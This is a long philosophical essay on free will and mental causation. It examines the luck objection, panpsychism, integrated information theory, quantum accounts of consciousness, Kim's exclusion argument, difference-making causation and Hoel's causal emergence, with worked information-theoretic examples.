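Even if chance affects what people choose, it may only make them lucky or unlucky. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart said he would feel less free if a quantum trigger in his brain might make him leap into the garden and eat a slug. Dwayne Moore, who has examined whether a physicalist can also be a libertarian, calls this the physical indeterminism luck objection. If physical processes produce every action and people don't control how the random ones turn out, it seems people don't control their actions either. Potter and Mitchell reply that no single random event produces a choice. They argue that noise is present throughout the brain and that organisms have evolved to act for reasons in spite of it.

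Peter van Inwagen's version of the objection doesn't involve stray quantum events. Jane has good reasons to spend her holiday in Hawaii and good reasons to spend it in Colorado. She decides on Hawaii. God then returns the universe to exactly how it was a minute before her decision and lets it run again, thousands of times. The proportion of replays in which she picks Hawaii will presumably settle near some value, such as 57%. Someone who had watched 726 replays would find it hard not to think that the next result was a matter of chance.

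Kane replies that either outcome would express something the person wanted. This explains why either choice would be rational, but not why Jane makes one rather than the other. Alfred Mele suggests that her earlier choices shaped the odds, so the odds are partly her own doing. But those earlier choices were either undetermined too or followed from a character she didn't create, which leads back to Strawson's regress.

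Potter and Mitchell deny that the odds exist before Jane starts to deliberate. They agree with Robert Nozick that people assign weights to their reasons as they decide, rather than starting with fixed weights. They find support in widely used neuroscience models, in which evidence for several options builds up noisily until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. The brain can raise or lower this threshold depending on how urgent the decision is. Following Lara Buchak, they also point out that any number of replays will produce some proportion, but that this doesn't prove there was a true value for it to approach.

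This is a fair reply to anyone who imagines a roulette wheel in Jane's head, already marked with her options. But if the openness comes from quantum theory, the odds do too. On the usual understanding, the theory gives a probability for each outcome given the complete state a minute earlier, and this takes into account all the weighing she is about to do.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson questions this assumption. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, he discusses uncertainty to which nobody can assign probabilities, called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. He speculates that some quantum states left over from the early universe are uncertain in this way and that brains might amplify them. If so, nobody could copy Ruth's brain exactly enough to predict her choices or work out reliable odds, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied perfectly. Aaronson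 calls this "Knightian freedom" and doesn't claim that it amounts to free will. He accepts that a machine that could scan people and predict them well would refute the idea. Knightian freedom would undermine van Inwagen's story, but it wouldn't give Ruth more control, because she can't control a photon from the early universe any more than she can control the digits in Hossenfelder's function.

Pereboom's argument is known as the disappearing-agent objection. If only earlier events can cause the choice, and they leave a 50% chance of each option, then nothing about the shopper settles which one is chosen. Pereboom concludes that the shopper lacks the control that moral responsibility requires.

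Mele points out that "settles" is ambiguous. If it means "guarantees in advance", the objection begs the question, because libertarians hold that nothing guarantees a free choice in advance. If it means "explains", Potter and Mitchell can answer that the shopper settles the matter by coming to give one reason more weight. But we can then ask why the shopper gave it more weight. If their character and reasons explain this fully, the openness contributed nothing, as Kokko argued about Luther. If nothing explains it, the choice still depends on luck, only at an earlier stage.

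Potter and Mitchell agree with Pereboom that the agent disappears if separate desires and beliefs do all the causing. They say the whole organism decides, when activity across the brain settles into a state that satisfies the organism's many needs and goals well enough. This is a plausible picture of deciding, and compatibilists could adopt it unchanged. But it doesn't explain why the shopper would deserve credit for giving the money away if the same organism in the same condition could just as easily have bought the cake.

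O'Connor can answer Pereboom more directly by saying that the shopper settles whether to give the money away, using a power that belongs to the shopper and not to any event. He then has to explain how this power fits with the physical odds. If people use it in ways that shift the odds, physics is wrong about brains. O'Connor could instead suppose that people use the power freely and the results still match the odds. Half of all shoppers in this exact physical state would then give the money away, as physics predicts, although nothing made them conform to the prediction. Pereboom thinks that such a match across all the free choices people ever make would be a wild coincidence.

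## Views that treat consciousness as fundamental

O'Connor credits the whole person with a power to choose, but it is unclear where in nature such a power could come from. Some philosophers and scientists think finding its source looks hopeless only because we start with mindless particles and try to build a decision-maker out of them. They propose starting with consciousness instead. This would remove the need to explain how mindless matter produces a mind, and they hope it would also account for the person who acts.

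In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, Carroll asks whether mental features, if added to the basic description of the world, would change how matter behaves. If they would, he wants to see the equations, since known physics has passed every test at the energies found in a brain. If they wouldn't, he doubts that they explain anything. Applied to agency, his question is whether these features change what any particle in Ruth's brain does and, if not, what they add to her choosing tea.

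### What matter is in itself

The philosopher Philip Goff defends panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter everywhere. In *Panpsychism and Free Will*, he argues that physicists describe what matter does but not what it is in itself. They describe mass, for example, by how things attract each other and resist acceleration, and charge by how things attract and repel each other. Goff suggests that mass and charge are, in themselves, extremely simple forms of experience. On this view, a rock need not be conscious, although the particles in it are. The idea goes back to Bertrand Russell's work in the 1920s.

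In the simplest version of this view, particles behave exactly as physicists expect. Carroll, in *The Zombie Argument for Physicalism (Contra Panpsychism)*, compares a purely physical world with one that behaves identically but is made of consciousness underneath. People in both worlds say they have experiences, and the same movements of particles explain why they say it. Carroll concludes that the added consciousness explains nothing anyone does. Goff had compared consciousness to the hardware that runs a program. Carroll replies that if the same program can run on different hardware, the kind of hardware doesn't explain the result, just as a cup stays up equally well on a wooden table or an iron one.

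Goff replies in *A Surprise Point of Agreement With Sean Carroll* (2021) that hardware still affects what happens. He thinks that if consciousness underlies his behaviour as his laptop's hardware underlies Microsoft Word, it has as much of a causal role as anyone could reasonably want.

He is right that an iron table holds up the cup. But people who worry about agency want Ruth's wish to sleep to make a difference, and on this version anything that behaved the same way could have replaced the experiences in her particles without changing her order. Nagel also had sensations in his picture of the world and still found nobody acting, so giving electrons sensations only adds more of what he had already included. This kind of panpsychism might help explain pain, but it does not close the agency gap.

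### Particles that choose

Goff therefore considers a bolder view, which he calls pan-agentialism. We usually think a power needs a trigger, as when a fragile glass breaks because something hits it. According to pan-agentialism, powers have no triggers, and things, even electrons, use them when they choose to.

Goff explains why such a world is regular, rather than chaotic as one would expect, with a principle he calls Desire Magnetism. A creature will inevitably do something if it has a strong urge to do it, has no contrary urge, knows it can do it and has no idea that there are reasons for or against anything. A hungry toddler reaches for a piece of cheese in this way. Each particle gives later particles urges of this kind, and they always follow them. Strictly speaking, the particles are free, but they are "too stupid to do anything other than follow their inclinations".

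If a particle will inevitably act on its urge, it is hard to see how it could have done otherwise. Goff compares the particle to an all-powerful and perfectly good God, who could torture children for fun but would not do so in any possible circumstances. Similarly, he argues, a particle has the power to hold back but never will. Most libertarians think free will requires more than a power of this kind.

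People are different because they can recognise reasons. Goff describes Anushka, who thinks that eating cheese is wrong but craves the piece in front of her. She may follow the craving or her conscience. Goff answers the objection about luck by adapting an idea from the philosopher E. J. Lowe. He argues that Anushka's choice wouldn't be random, because a random event isn't a response to anything and she would be responding either to what she sees as a moral reason or to a craving. Like Kane's reply to van Inwagen, this doesn't explain why she makes one choice rather than the other.

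According to pan-agentialism, when Anushka acts on her conscience, the particles in her brain behave differently from what physics predicts, because the laws of physics describe only particles following their urges. Goff accepts causal closure, since he thinks the actions of a mind are the actions of a brain, but he denies that there is always a sufficient cause at the level of particles.

Goff says that no peer-reviewed paper has shown that the powers of any large part of the brain come entirely from its neurons and their chemicals. David Papineau has argued that the laws of physics can probably explain every event in the brain, because nobody has found an exception. Goff replies that Papineau doesn't say what we would observe if, for example, the cerebellum had powers of its own. The complaint is reasonable, but Goff doesn't say what we would observe either. His view suggests that physics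 should fail when Anushka resists the cheese and hold when she gives in. However, he adds in a footnote that cravings may also cause departures from physics, so even this contrast is uncertain.

Goff argues that pan-agentialism is coherent and consistent with observation, and that anyone who already believes in consciousness and libertarian agent causation has good reason to take it seriously. He says explicitly that he hasn't shown it to be true or even plausible. Its main advantage is that human choice would no longer be a strange exception in a world where everything else happens by compulsion.

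But the advantage is smaller than it looks. Goff thinks a particle might experience its options as nothing more than "DO!", and that only creatures with complex minds understand reasons. In his view, this understanding makes a brain depart from physics. New behaviour therefore still appears only in highly organised matter, as it does with Wilson's unknown force, and the claim that electrons choose does not help explain it.

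### Integrated information theory

In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) try to defend free will without changing what particles do. They base their argument on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed to explain consciousness. They think that on the usual view, where decisions emerge from neurons, people are just "carried along for the ride".

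Integrated information theory starts with features that Tononi and colleagues think every experience must have. An experience exists for the person who has it, is specific, unified and structured, and has definite limits. The researchers then look for physical systems with matching features. They define physical existence as cause–effect power, the ability to affect things and be affected by them.

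To measure how unified a system is, one first works out how likely each of its possible states is to lead to each of the others. These probabilities show how much information the system's present state, taken as a whole, gives about its past and future. The measure, φ (phi), is how much of this information is lost when the system is cut in two where the loss is smallest. If two switches each copy the other every second, cutting the connections between them destroys information, so φ is above zero. If each switch copies only itself, φ is zero because the cut makes no difference.

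When several systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ counts as a conscious whole. A second quantity, Φ, adds up the contributions of all the parts and relations in that whole's causal structure and is supposed to measure how much consciousness there is. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a human brain. Tononi and colleagues think, based on approximations and evidence from brain injuries, that the conscious whole lies mainly towards the back of the cortex. The cerebellum has many more neurons than the cortex, but people can lose it without losing consciousness as a direct result. According to the theory, this is because its wiring is less integrated.

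Applied to Ruth, their argument for free will is roughly this:

1. Only what exists for itself exists in the full sense. Everything else exists only for some observer.
2. Where physical systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ exists for itself.
3. While Ruth is conscious, that system is the whole that corresponds to her experience, so the neurons in it do not also exist in the full sense.
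4. Her options, reasons and decision are parts of that experience.
5. Only what exists in the full sense can be a cause in the full sense.
6. So Ruth causes her request for tea, and her neurons don't.

Tononi and colleagues say that freedom requires "a fork in the mind". Ruth must be aware of both drinks and able to weigh reasons for them, but they needn't both be physically possible choices. They accept that a fast enough computer might one day predict her choice from her neurons before she makes it. In their view this wouldn't make her less free, because predicting an event is different from causing it. If two rows of dominoes start to fall at the same moment, a falling domino in one row lets us predict what will happen in both, but it causes only the next domino in its own row to fall.

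The example shows that prediction and causation are different, but it doesn't show that Ruth's neurons cause nothing. Someone could stop one row of dominoes and leave the other falling, because the rows consist of different dominoes, but nobody could change Ruth's decision without also changing some of her neurons. Since the theory leaves every particle's behaviour unchanged, it adds only a claim about which thing should be called the cause.

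That claim addresses Nagel's worry, because it puts a subject with definite limits into the physical picture. But it depends heavily on the premise that only conscious wholes can be causes in the full sense. Tononi and colleagues accept that a rock rolling downhill and crushing an empty car is only "dust causing dust". Their view also implies that when Ruth falls into a dreamless sleep, much smaller systems in her brain start to exist in their own right, and stop doing so when she wakes up. Someone who finds this incredible could agree that Ruth is conscious and her neurons aren't, and still think that neurons and rocks are causes.

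### Simulated brains and the charge of dualism

According to the theory, a computer that perfectly simulated Ruth's brain would have no free will. Tononi and colleagues describe a system of four logic gates and a simple computer of 117 gates that simulates it. The two behave in the same way, but the four gates form a single whole with φ above zero, while the computer as a whole has a φ of zero. A simulated Ruth would go through the same steps and ask for tea, but nobody would be making a decision. Tononi and colleagues also deny free will to digital computers as currently built, however intelligently they behave, but leave aside quantum computers and machines whose circuits fully copy the structure of a brain.

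This consequence also exposes a weakness, because if a machine without a conscious whole can do everything Ruth does, being a conscious whole isn't needed for any of it. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025) raise the general problem in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*. They think it is unclear what a structure explains if it is independent of the mechanisms that produce a system's behaviour. Tononi and colleagues could reply that the structure explains who is acting rather than what gets done.

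Yurchenko (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory 4.0 is both Weakly Panpsychist and Strongly Dualist*, argues that the theory's account of free will is either circular or just a postulate. The theory starts from the fact that experience exists, which nobody can doubt, and moves to a kind of physical existence that includes causal power. But an argument for free will has to prove that consciousness has causal power. Yurchenko also objects to what Tononi and colleagues call the "great divide of being", between what exists for itself and what exists only for observers. He thinks this is the old dualism of mind and body, and that it gives each action two causes, one in the mind and one in the brain.

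The objection about two causes doesn't apply to Tononi and colleagues, who deny that the neurons are a second cause. They also reject dualism, because they don't think a brain exists in the full sense alongside the experience. The charge of circularity is harder to answer, because even though nobody can doubt their own experience, one can easily doubt that only things with experience can cause anything.

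Tononi and colleagues propose to test their view by comparing four ways in which someone's hand might move:

- as a reflex, after a tap on a tendon
- because a magnetic pulse stimulates the brain's motor area
- because the person feels an urge to move it
- because the person has thought about which charity to support

They predict that the cause will lie outside the conscious whole for the reflex and the pulse, in a small part of it for the urge, and in a large part for the charitable choice. These results would support the theory's account of where decisions happen in the brain. But the results wouldn't rule out the neurons involved as causes, because someone who thinks that neurons do all the causing could expect the same results.

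### A quantum state that chooses

The physicist Giacomo Mauro D'Ariano and the microprocessor designer Federico Faggin give consciousness a role in quantum events. In *Hard Problem and Free Will* (2020), they propose that consciousness is a system's experience of its own information. They assume that experiences can't be shared, even in principle. Ordinary information can always be copied, but an unknown quantum state can't, so they conclude that experience must consist of quantum information.

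They also think that a conscious system must be in a pure state, meaning one described as completely as quantum theory allows. Their analogy is a coin under someone's hand. An onlooker can say only that heads and tails are equally likely, but the coin is definitely one or the other. In the same way, Ruth's experience is definite even if her friend can only guess at it.

A conscious state can usually change in several ways. Let ω be the state just before a choice and O_F the operation that goes with outcome F. The probability of that outcome is then

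p(F) = ‖O_F ω‖²

where the double lines stand for the length of the resulting vector. This is an ordinary quantum probability. D'Ariano and Faggin identify the outcome itself with free will. They call a will free if outside observers can't predict it and their failure isn't due to ignorance. They add that the outcome is random only for others, since the conscious system knows precisely what it is.

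However, knowing an outcome is different from controlling it. If conscious states really choose, but always in line with the formula, we could not tell choice from chance by counting people's choices. The match between the choices and the formula would also be the sort of coincidence that Pereboom found incredible in O'Connor's view.

The experiments that D'Ariano and Faggin suggest don't address this. One would look in conscious experience for the correlations that distinguish quantum systems from classical ones. If the measurements were three centimetres apart, they would have to happen within a tenth of a nanosecond of each other. Another would look for pairs of experiences that exclude each other, such as seeing the hidden shape in a *Magic Eye* picture as bulging outwards or curving inwards. The geometry of binocular vision already explains that reversal, however.

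They also suggest using memory to estimate the size of the quantum system behind an experience. They think memories are classical, so storing an experience loses some of it. If attention supplies M copies of a state with d dimensions, the best average match between the experience and the memory of it is (M + 1)/(M + d). For a single copy of the simplest quantum system, which has two dimensions, this is two-thirds. All of these experiments could at most show that experience is quantum, not that anyone chooses the outcomes.

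A view on which consciousness shifted the odds would be testable. Carroll writes the change as a replacement for the Born rule, which gives the probability of an outcome *a* from its amplitude ψₐ:

p(*a*) = |ψₐ|² becomes p(*a*) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ)

Here Mₐ stands for some mental feature of the situation. The Born rule has passed its tests so far, and Carroll calls the replacement a "wild modification" of physics. In *On the causal efficacy of qualia*, Brownstein (2025) accepts such a change. He thinks that experience would need no causal role if the Born rule were entirely correct, but that it must have one because people talk and write about what they feel.

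D'Ariano and Faggin say that their basic principle about consciousness doesn't affect physics, but also that their theory gives "causal power to subjectivity". These claims are in tension because, as long as the ordinary probabilities hold, the theory just gives a new name to an outcome that physicists call random.

The outcome may not even be random. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) makes this point against the physicist Eugene Wigner, who thought quantum mechanics couldn't be formulated consistently without mentioning consciousness. Bohm's deterministic theory reproduces quantum phenomena without mentioning consciousness, and on that theory observers fail to predict an outcome only because they don't know the particles' exact positions. If the theory is right, the outcome is already determined, so a conscious state can't choose it. D'Ariano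 and Faggin, however, reject explanations that rely on nonlocal influences, as Bohm's does, because they find them artificial.

### Freedom without physical effects

In *Freedom under Naturalistic Dualism*, Arturo Macías combines naturalistic dualism with epiphenomenalism. Naturalistic dualism, which he takes from the philosopher David Chalmers, treats consciousness as real and distinct from matter, although it arises from physical systems such as brains. Epiphenomenalism holds that physical events cause conscious states, which have no physical effects of their own. Macías allows that physicists could prove him wrong by finding particles whose behaviour they couldn't predict without taking consciousness into account.

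Macías thinks that freedom survives because it belongs to the subject's own view of the world. When Ruth considers her options, she pictures the futures that would follow from each action she could take. He calls this map of possible futures the scope of her freedom.

Macías connects the map to physics with a thought experiment about Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that can calculate the future from the laws of physics. Suppose the world is deterministic and the demon knows everything about it except the state of Ruth's brain. It could work out what would happen for every state her brain might be in. In some of these futures she drinks tea, and in others coffee. He calls this set of futures the brain's "degrees of freedom", and Ruth's map is a rough approximation of it. The laws of physics determine which future comes about.

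Macías agrees that freedom is an illusion, but only in the sense that the colour red is, since both exist in the mind and correspond to something in the physical world. This explains how Ruth can deliberate sensibly in a deterministic world, but it makes freedom too easy to have. The demon could do the same calculation for a thermostat, and Macías can reply only that a thermostat isn't conscious. That reply doesn't help with Luke, who is conscious but whose fear keeps him indoors. Some possible states of his brain would send him out for a walk, so going out is among his brain's degrees of freedom too.

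Macías compares a man who becomes violent because of a brain tumour and kills his wife with a man who has grown steadily more violent since puberty and does the same. He concludes that the two killers are equally responsible, whereas Coyne used a similar case to argue that neither kind of offender has free will. Macías says the tumour has already destroyed the good man who used to exist, and the man who remains is as bad as the other. People are horrified that a conscious being could want such a thing, and he thinks their horror is justified however the being came to want it.

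But if consciousness has no physical effects, neither man's conscious intention moved his hands. Each man's brain produced both the intention and the killing. We could still find the intention horrifying, as we might be horrified by a paralysed man who badly wanted to kill someone. But blaming a person for a killing normally implies that their intention helped cause it, and Macías can't say that about anyone's conscious intentions. Likewise, Ruth's experience of wanting to sleep accompanies her request for tea, but she would have said the same words without that experience.

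## Whether an intention can be a cause if neurons already are

Macías accepts that conscious intentions have no physical effects, which is easier for a dualist to accept than a physicalist. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that many physicalists must accept the same about all intentions. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), he considers this a greater threat than determinism. If beliefs and wishes caused nothing, people could not act or reason, because reasoning involves old beliefs causing new ones.

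Applied to Ruth, Kim's exclusion argument runs as follows:

1. Ruth's intention to ask for tea supervenes on the state of her brain.
2. That brain state is sufficient for the movements of her throat.
3. The intention and the brain state are distinct.
4. If an effect has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause and simultaneous with it is also a cause of the effect, except in odd cases such as two soldiers who each fire a fatal shot.
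5. Ruth's intention and her brain state are not like the two soldiers, because one depends on the other.
6. So her intention does not cause the movements of her throat.

The second premise comes from causal closure, and the fourth is Kim's exclusion principle. The exclusion principle applies even when one candidate cause depends on the other, unlike the premise about firing squads in the usual argument for physicalism.

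Carroll might reply that intentions cause requests and brain states cause movements of the throat, so they never cause the same effect. But Kim argues that the only way to cause something that supervenes is to cause what it supervenes on. To make a painting more beautiful, someone has to change the paint, and to get rid of a headache, someone has to change the brain. Ruth's intention could therefore cause a request only by moving her throat, which her neurons were already doing. Kim compares mental causes to the successive shadows of a moving car, which follow each other reliably without causing one another.

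List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, turn this into an argument against free will by adding that an action is free only if the agent's mental states cause it. They think this kind of argument underlies Sam Harris's claim that events in his brain chose his coffee for him.

### Why weak emergence is the main target

Most of the other positions make it easy to avoid the conclusion. Believers in strong emergence deny that the brain state is sufficient, and people who identify minds with brains deny that the intention and the brain state are two things. Macías accepts the conclusion. But believers in weak emergence usually accept all of the first three premises. They accept the third because many other firing patterns could have made up the same intention.

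Chance in the brain would not help them, since closure doesn't require determinism. List and Menzies also give a version of the argument that replaces sufficiency with high probability. Let I be Ruth's intention, B the exact brain state that realises it, and T her asking for tea. Suppose that the intention makes the request 95% likely and that the finer details of the brain state make no further difference. Then

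Pr(T | B) = Pr(T | B and I) = Pr(T | I) = 0.95

The brain state can't occur without the intention, and given the intention, the brain state's other details don't change how likely the request is. So the brain state makes the request exactly as likely as the intention does, and Kim can again ask what the intention adds.

### Identifying the intention with the brain state

Kim himself rejects the third premise for intentions. He would first define an intention by its causal role. An intention to have tea, for example, might be a state that typically results from reasons for having tea and typically leads to asking for it. Neuroscientists could then look for the state that plays this role in Ruth. If they found that a certain firing pattern did so at five o'clock, her intention then would be that firing pattern and would have all its causal powers. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Qualia and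 Mental Causation in a Physical World* points out that materialists in the tradition of David Armstrong don't think the exclusion argument targets them, because it applies only to non-physical properties.

Davidson's claim that the event of intending is also a physical event leaves open whether its being an intention makes any difference to what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The sound has a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever it meant. Similarly, the event in Ruth's brain might be an intention and might move her throat, even though its being an intention had nothing to do with the movement. Davidson replied that events cause their effects, but not in virtue of any of their properties. Most of his critics thought this evaded the problem. Kim's definition deals with it better,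 since on his account Ruth's being in that mental state just is her being in a brain state that plays the role.

The drawback of Kim's reduction is that intentions no longer form a unified kind. If the same intention is one firing pattern in Ruth, another in her friend and a different state in an octopus, Kim accepts that these states will differ in what they cause. He thinks neuroscientists can carry out the reduction species by species, or even for one person at one time. But Ruth's friend understands why Ruth asked for tea without knowing anything about her neurons, and an explanation that applied only to Ruth's brain at five o'clock would leave out what her choice has in common with other people's.

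Kim also doubts that this works for feelings. He thinks two people could have inverted experiences, with one seeing red where the other sees green, without any difference in what causes those experiences or what they cause. If feelings can't be reduced, the exclusion argument still applies to them, so the way Ruth's tiredness felt would not be a cause, even though her intention would be.

### A pigeon that pecks at red things

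In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at anything red. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The scarlet colour was enough to make her peck, but she would have pecked at a crimson triangle too. Yablo thinks the triangle's redness is the better candidate for the cause, because a cause should be proportional to its effect. "Scarlet" is more specific than necessary to explain the peck, and "coloured" would not be specific enough. On his view, Ruth's intention relates to her brain state roughly as red relates to scarlet.

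List and Menzies worked out a similar idea in *Nonreductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle* (2009). In its simplest form, C is the difference-making cause of E if two conditions hold:

- If C were to occur, E would occur.
- If C were not to occur, E would not occur.

Both candidates in Ruth's case meet the first condition, but only one clearly meets the second.

| Candidate cause | What Ruth does if it occurs | What she does if it doesn't |
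|---|---|---|
| Her intention to ask for tea | Asks for tea | Asks for coffee, or for nothing |
| The exact firing pattern in her brain | Asks for tea | Probably still asks for tea, because a slightly different pattern would have realised the same intention |

So the intention makes the difference and the exact firing pattern does not, although the pattern was sufficient for what she said. This contradicts the exclusion principle. List and Menzies give a similar example that doesn't involve minds. When boiling water cracks a sealed flask, the exact motion of the molecules is sufficient for the crack, but other motions would also have cracked the flask. It would have stayed whole only if the water hadn't boiled. List makes this kind of causal control a condition of free will.

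The result depends on Ruth's brain. If even a tiny change in the firing pattern would have stopped her from asking for tea, the exact pattern would have made a difference too. List and Menzies therefore treat whether a mental state is the difference-maker in a given case as an empirical question.

Neuroscientists rarely describe exact firing patterns, though. They more often report that activity in some region rose above a threshold, which also leaves out detail. If Ruth asks for tea whenever that activity crosses the threshold and never otherwise, the activity meets both conditions too. The difference-making account then shows only that her intention matters more than the exact arrangement of her neurons, not that it matters *rather than* anything neural. The weaker claim may be all a physicalist needs, but List and Menzies suggest the stronger one when they talk about mental causes excluding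 physical ones.

The account also changes what closure can mean. If only difference-makers count as causes, Ruth's request may have a mental cause and no physical cause at the moment she forms the intention. Russo (2016) notes in *Kim's dilemma* that Yablo and the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker accept this, and keep closure only as a claim about sufficient conditions. List and Menzies word their own closure premise that way. This restriction seems harmless, since the success of physics supports the claim that earlier physical states are sufficient for later ones, or fix their chances, but gives no special support to the claim that those states are difference-makers in List and Menzies's sense.

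### Kim on production

Kim thinks that this kind of dependence isn't enough for agency. He takes a cause to be something that produces its effect, as when one billiard ball strikes another and moves it. List and Menzies take a cause to be something whose presence or absence makes the difference to whether the effect happens. Both sides could therefore agree on what Ruth would have said in other circumstances and still disagree about whether her intention caused anything.

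He mainly objects that the difference-making account doesn't explain why the two conditions hold. Perhaps the only reason Ruth would not have asked for tea without the intention is that her neurons would then have been in a different state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the worry that the mental property is a "freeloader" on a physical property that actually causes the effect.

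One could test for freeloading by removing the intention, keeping everything else about the brain the same and asking whether Ruth would still say "tea". It seems she would. Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer discussed this kind of test and replied that it works equally well in reverse. If we keep the intention and remove the physical property that realises it, she would also still say "tea". Since nobody wants to conclude that her neurons did nothing, LePore and Loewer think the test is too demanding. (If physicalism is true, the first half of the test is also impossible, because the same brain state can't occur without the intention.)

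Loewer also argues that the fundamental laws and facts of physics make the relevant conditionals true, so Kim's question has an answer. On his view, an effect can have both a mental and a physical cause, because a movement can depend on several things at once. Having both would be a problem only if causes had to produce their effects, since one of the two producers would then be redundant.

Russo uses muscle physiology to show that Kim's requirement may be too strong. Inside a muscle fibre, molecules of myosin are ready to pull on filaments of actin, but another protein blocks the places where they would attach. A nerve signal releases calcium, which causes the blocking protein to move aside, and the muscle contracts. The signal removes something that was preventing the contraction rather than pushing the muscle, as pulling out a plug lets water run out of a bath. Philosophers call this double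 prevention. If causes must produce their effects through an unbroken transfer of something such as energy, then neither Ruth's intention nor her neurons caused her throat to move.

Kim could reply that her intention produces something earlier in the chain, such as her trying to speak. Russo finds it odd to hold that beliefs and desires cause people to try to bake a cake but never cause the baking. The reply would also make the exclusion argument less interesting, because the argument would then threaten only people's trying to do things.

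This is a strong answer to Kim if production means the transfer of energy. It is weaker against someone who just feels that Ruth should bring about her request, not merely be one of the things it depends on. That feeling is close to Nagel's, and a pair of conditionals won't remove it. But physics gives it little support. As Torek pointed out, a complete microscopic description contains no one-way causation, so neurons don't have it any more than intentions do.

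### Sharing powers

Jessica Wilson and Sydney Shoemaker accept that causes have powers but deny that the brain state's powers compete with the intention's. On their view, a higher-level state has only some of the powers of the state that realises it, which is how Wilson defines weak emergence.

A scarlet triangle can make Sophie peck because it is red. It can also get a peck from a pigeon rewarded only for pecking at scarlet, which a crimson triangle can't do. Red therefore has a subset of scarlet's powers. Similarly, Ruth's intention has the power to make her say "tea" and to stop her reaching for the coffee. Her exact firing pattern has these powers too, but it can also produce a particular trace on an electrode that a different realisation of the same intention would not.

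If that is right, the intention and the brain state are both causes, but only one power is exercised. Suppose ten soldiers fire at a man and a single bullet hits and kills him. The volley and the bullet both killed him, but not independently, because the volley killed him by including the bullet. Wilson and Shoemaker can therefore keep the third premise, that the intention and the brain state are distinct, and still deny that the movement of Ruth's throat has two competing causes.

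The comparison also shows where Kim would object. The volley is a cause only because of the bullet, so one of the two must be a cause in its own right. Wilson can say that the intention is like the bullet, since it contains exactly the powers that mattered. Kim can say that those powers belong to the brain state in the first place, and that calling some of them an "intention" adds nothing to what happens. I don't think either description follows from the idea of a subset, which explains how the intention and the brain state can share powers but doesn't determine which of them the powers belong to.

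In *Nonreductive physicalism or emergent dualism*, Timothy O'Connor and John Ross Churchill argue that Kim's exclusion argument is basically sound but depends on the view that causes act through powers, which Kim doesn't acknowledge in his official presentations. If they are right, someone who doesn't believe in powers has little reason to worry about it. Wilson and Shoemaker do believe in them, so they face the argument in its most serious form.

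### Counting bits

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to measure whether a higher level can have more causal power than a lower one. He published his theory of causal emergence in 2013 with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi. Tononi's integrated information theory is a more drastic answer to Kim, because under it neurons inside a conscious whole are not causes in the full sense.

The original theory uses a quantity called effective information. It is the average amount by which knowing a system's present state reduces uncertainty about its next state, when the system is set to each of its possible states equally often.

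Suppose a system has eight microstates. Seven of them move at random among themselves, so that each is equally likely to lead to any of the seven, including itself. The eighth always stays where it is. If we set the system to each state equally often, all eight are equally likely to come next, which gives log₂8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. If we know that the system is in one of the seven, log₂7 ≈ 2.81 bits remain, and if it is in the eighth, none do. So

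EI_micro = 3 − (7/8) × log₂7 ≈ 3 − 2.46 = 0.54 bits

Now group the seven wandering states into a single large-scale state and leave the eighth alone. Each of the two large-scale states always leads to itself. If we set the system to each equally often, there is one bit of uncertainty about what comes next, and knowing the present state removes all of it:

EI_macro = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

The lower level completely determines the higher one, yet the higher level has more effective information. Hoel thought this reversed Kim's argument, because the higher level had more causal power and could exclude the lower.

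Critics objected to setting every state equally often, and the example shows why this matters. At the lower level, we put the system in the eighth state one time in eight, but at the higher level we do so half the time. If we kept the same proportions at both levels, the large-scale states would occur seven-eighths and one-eighth of the time, and the effective information would be

(7/8) × log₂(8/7) + (1/8) × log₂8 ≈ 0.54 bits

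This is exactly what it was at the lower level. The whole gain therefore came from changing how often we chose the eighth state.

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) defends treating the states at each level equally. Otherwise, he says, anyone measuring how a light switch affects a bulb would have to weight the switch's positions by the atoms involved. But he no longer wants the theory to depend on that choice. He now starts with sufficiency and necessity, two features he finds in many definitions of causation. A cause is sufficient to the extent that it makes its effect certain, and necessary to the extent that nothing else would have led to the effect. The version of the new measure closest to the old one in effect divides effective information by the maximum possible for a system with the same number of states.

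Some systems also show emergence under the revised theory but not under the old one. In one of his examples, eight microstates form two groups of four, and the system moves at random among the states in its current group.

| System | Level | Old measure | New measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states and one | Eight microstates | 0.54 bits | 0.18 |
| Seven states and one | Two groups | 1 bit | 1 |
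| Four states and four | Eight microstates | 1 bit | 0.33 |
| Four states and four | Two groups | 1 bit | 1 |

For the two groups of four, the old measure has the same value at both levels, so there is no emergence under the 2013 theory. Under the new theory, there is a gain of 0.67. Hoel also no longer looks for a single best level. He now follows a path from the most detailed description to less detailed ones and credits each step with whatever it adds, so the higher level no longer excludes the lower.

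In the system of seven states and one, the new measure still rises from 0.18 to 0.54 when the proportions are the same at both levels. It rises because the same amount of information is a larger share of the one bit that two states can carry than of the three bits that eight can carry.

These numbers are also hard to use against Kim, because the microstate is still sufficient for the large-scale result, as his second premise requires. Someone who knows that the system is in, say, the third microstate can't predict the next microstate, but they can be certain that it will be one of the seven. The third microstate isn't necessary, because any of the other six would have led to the same large-scale result. Hoel makes the same point about a thermostat that reads 20°C, since many arrangements of the air molecules would have produced that reading. His answer to Kim is therefore a quantified version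 of difference-making, and anyone who insists on production can reject it for the same reasons.

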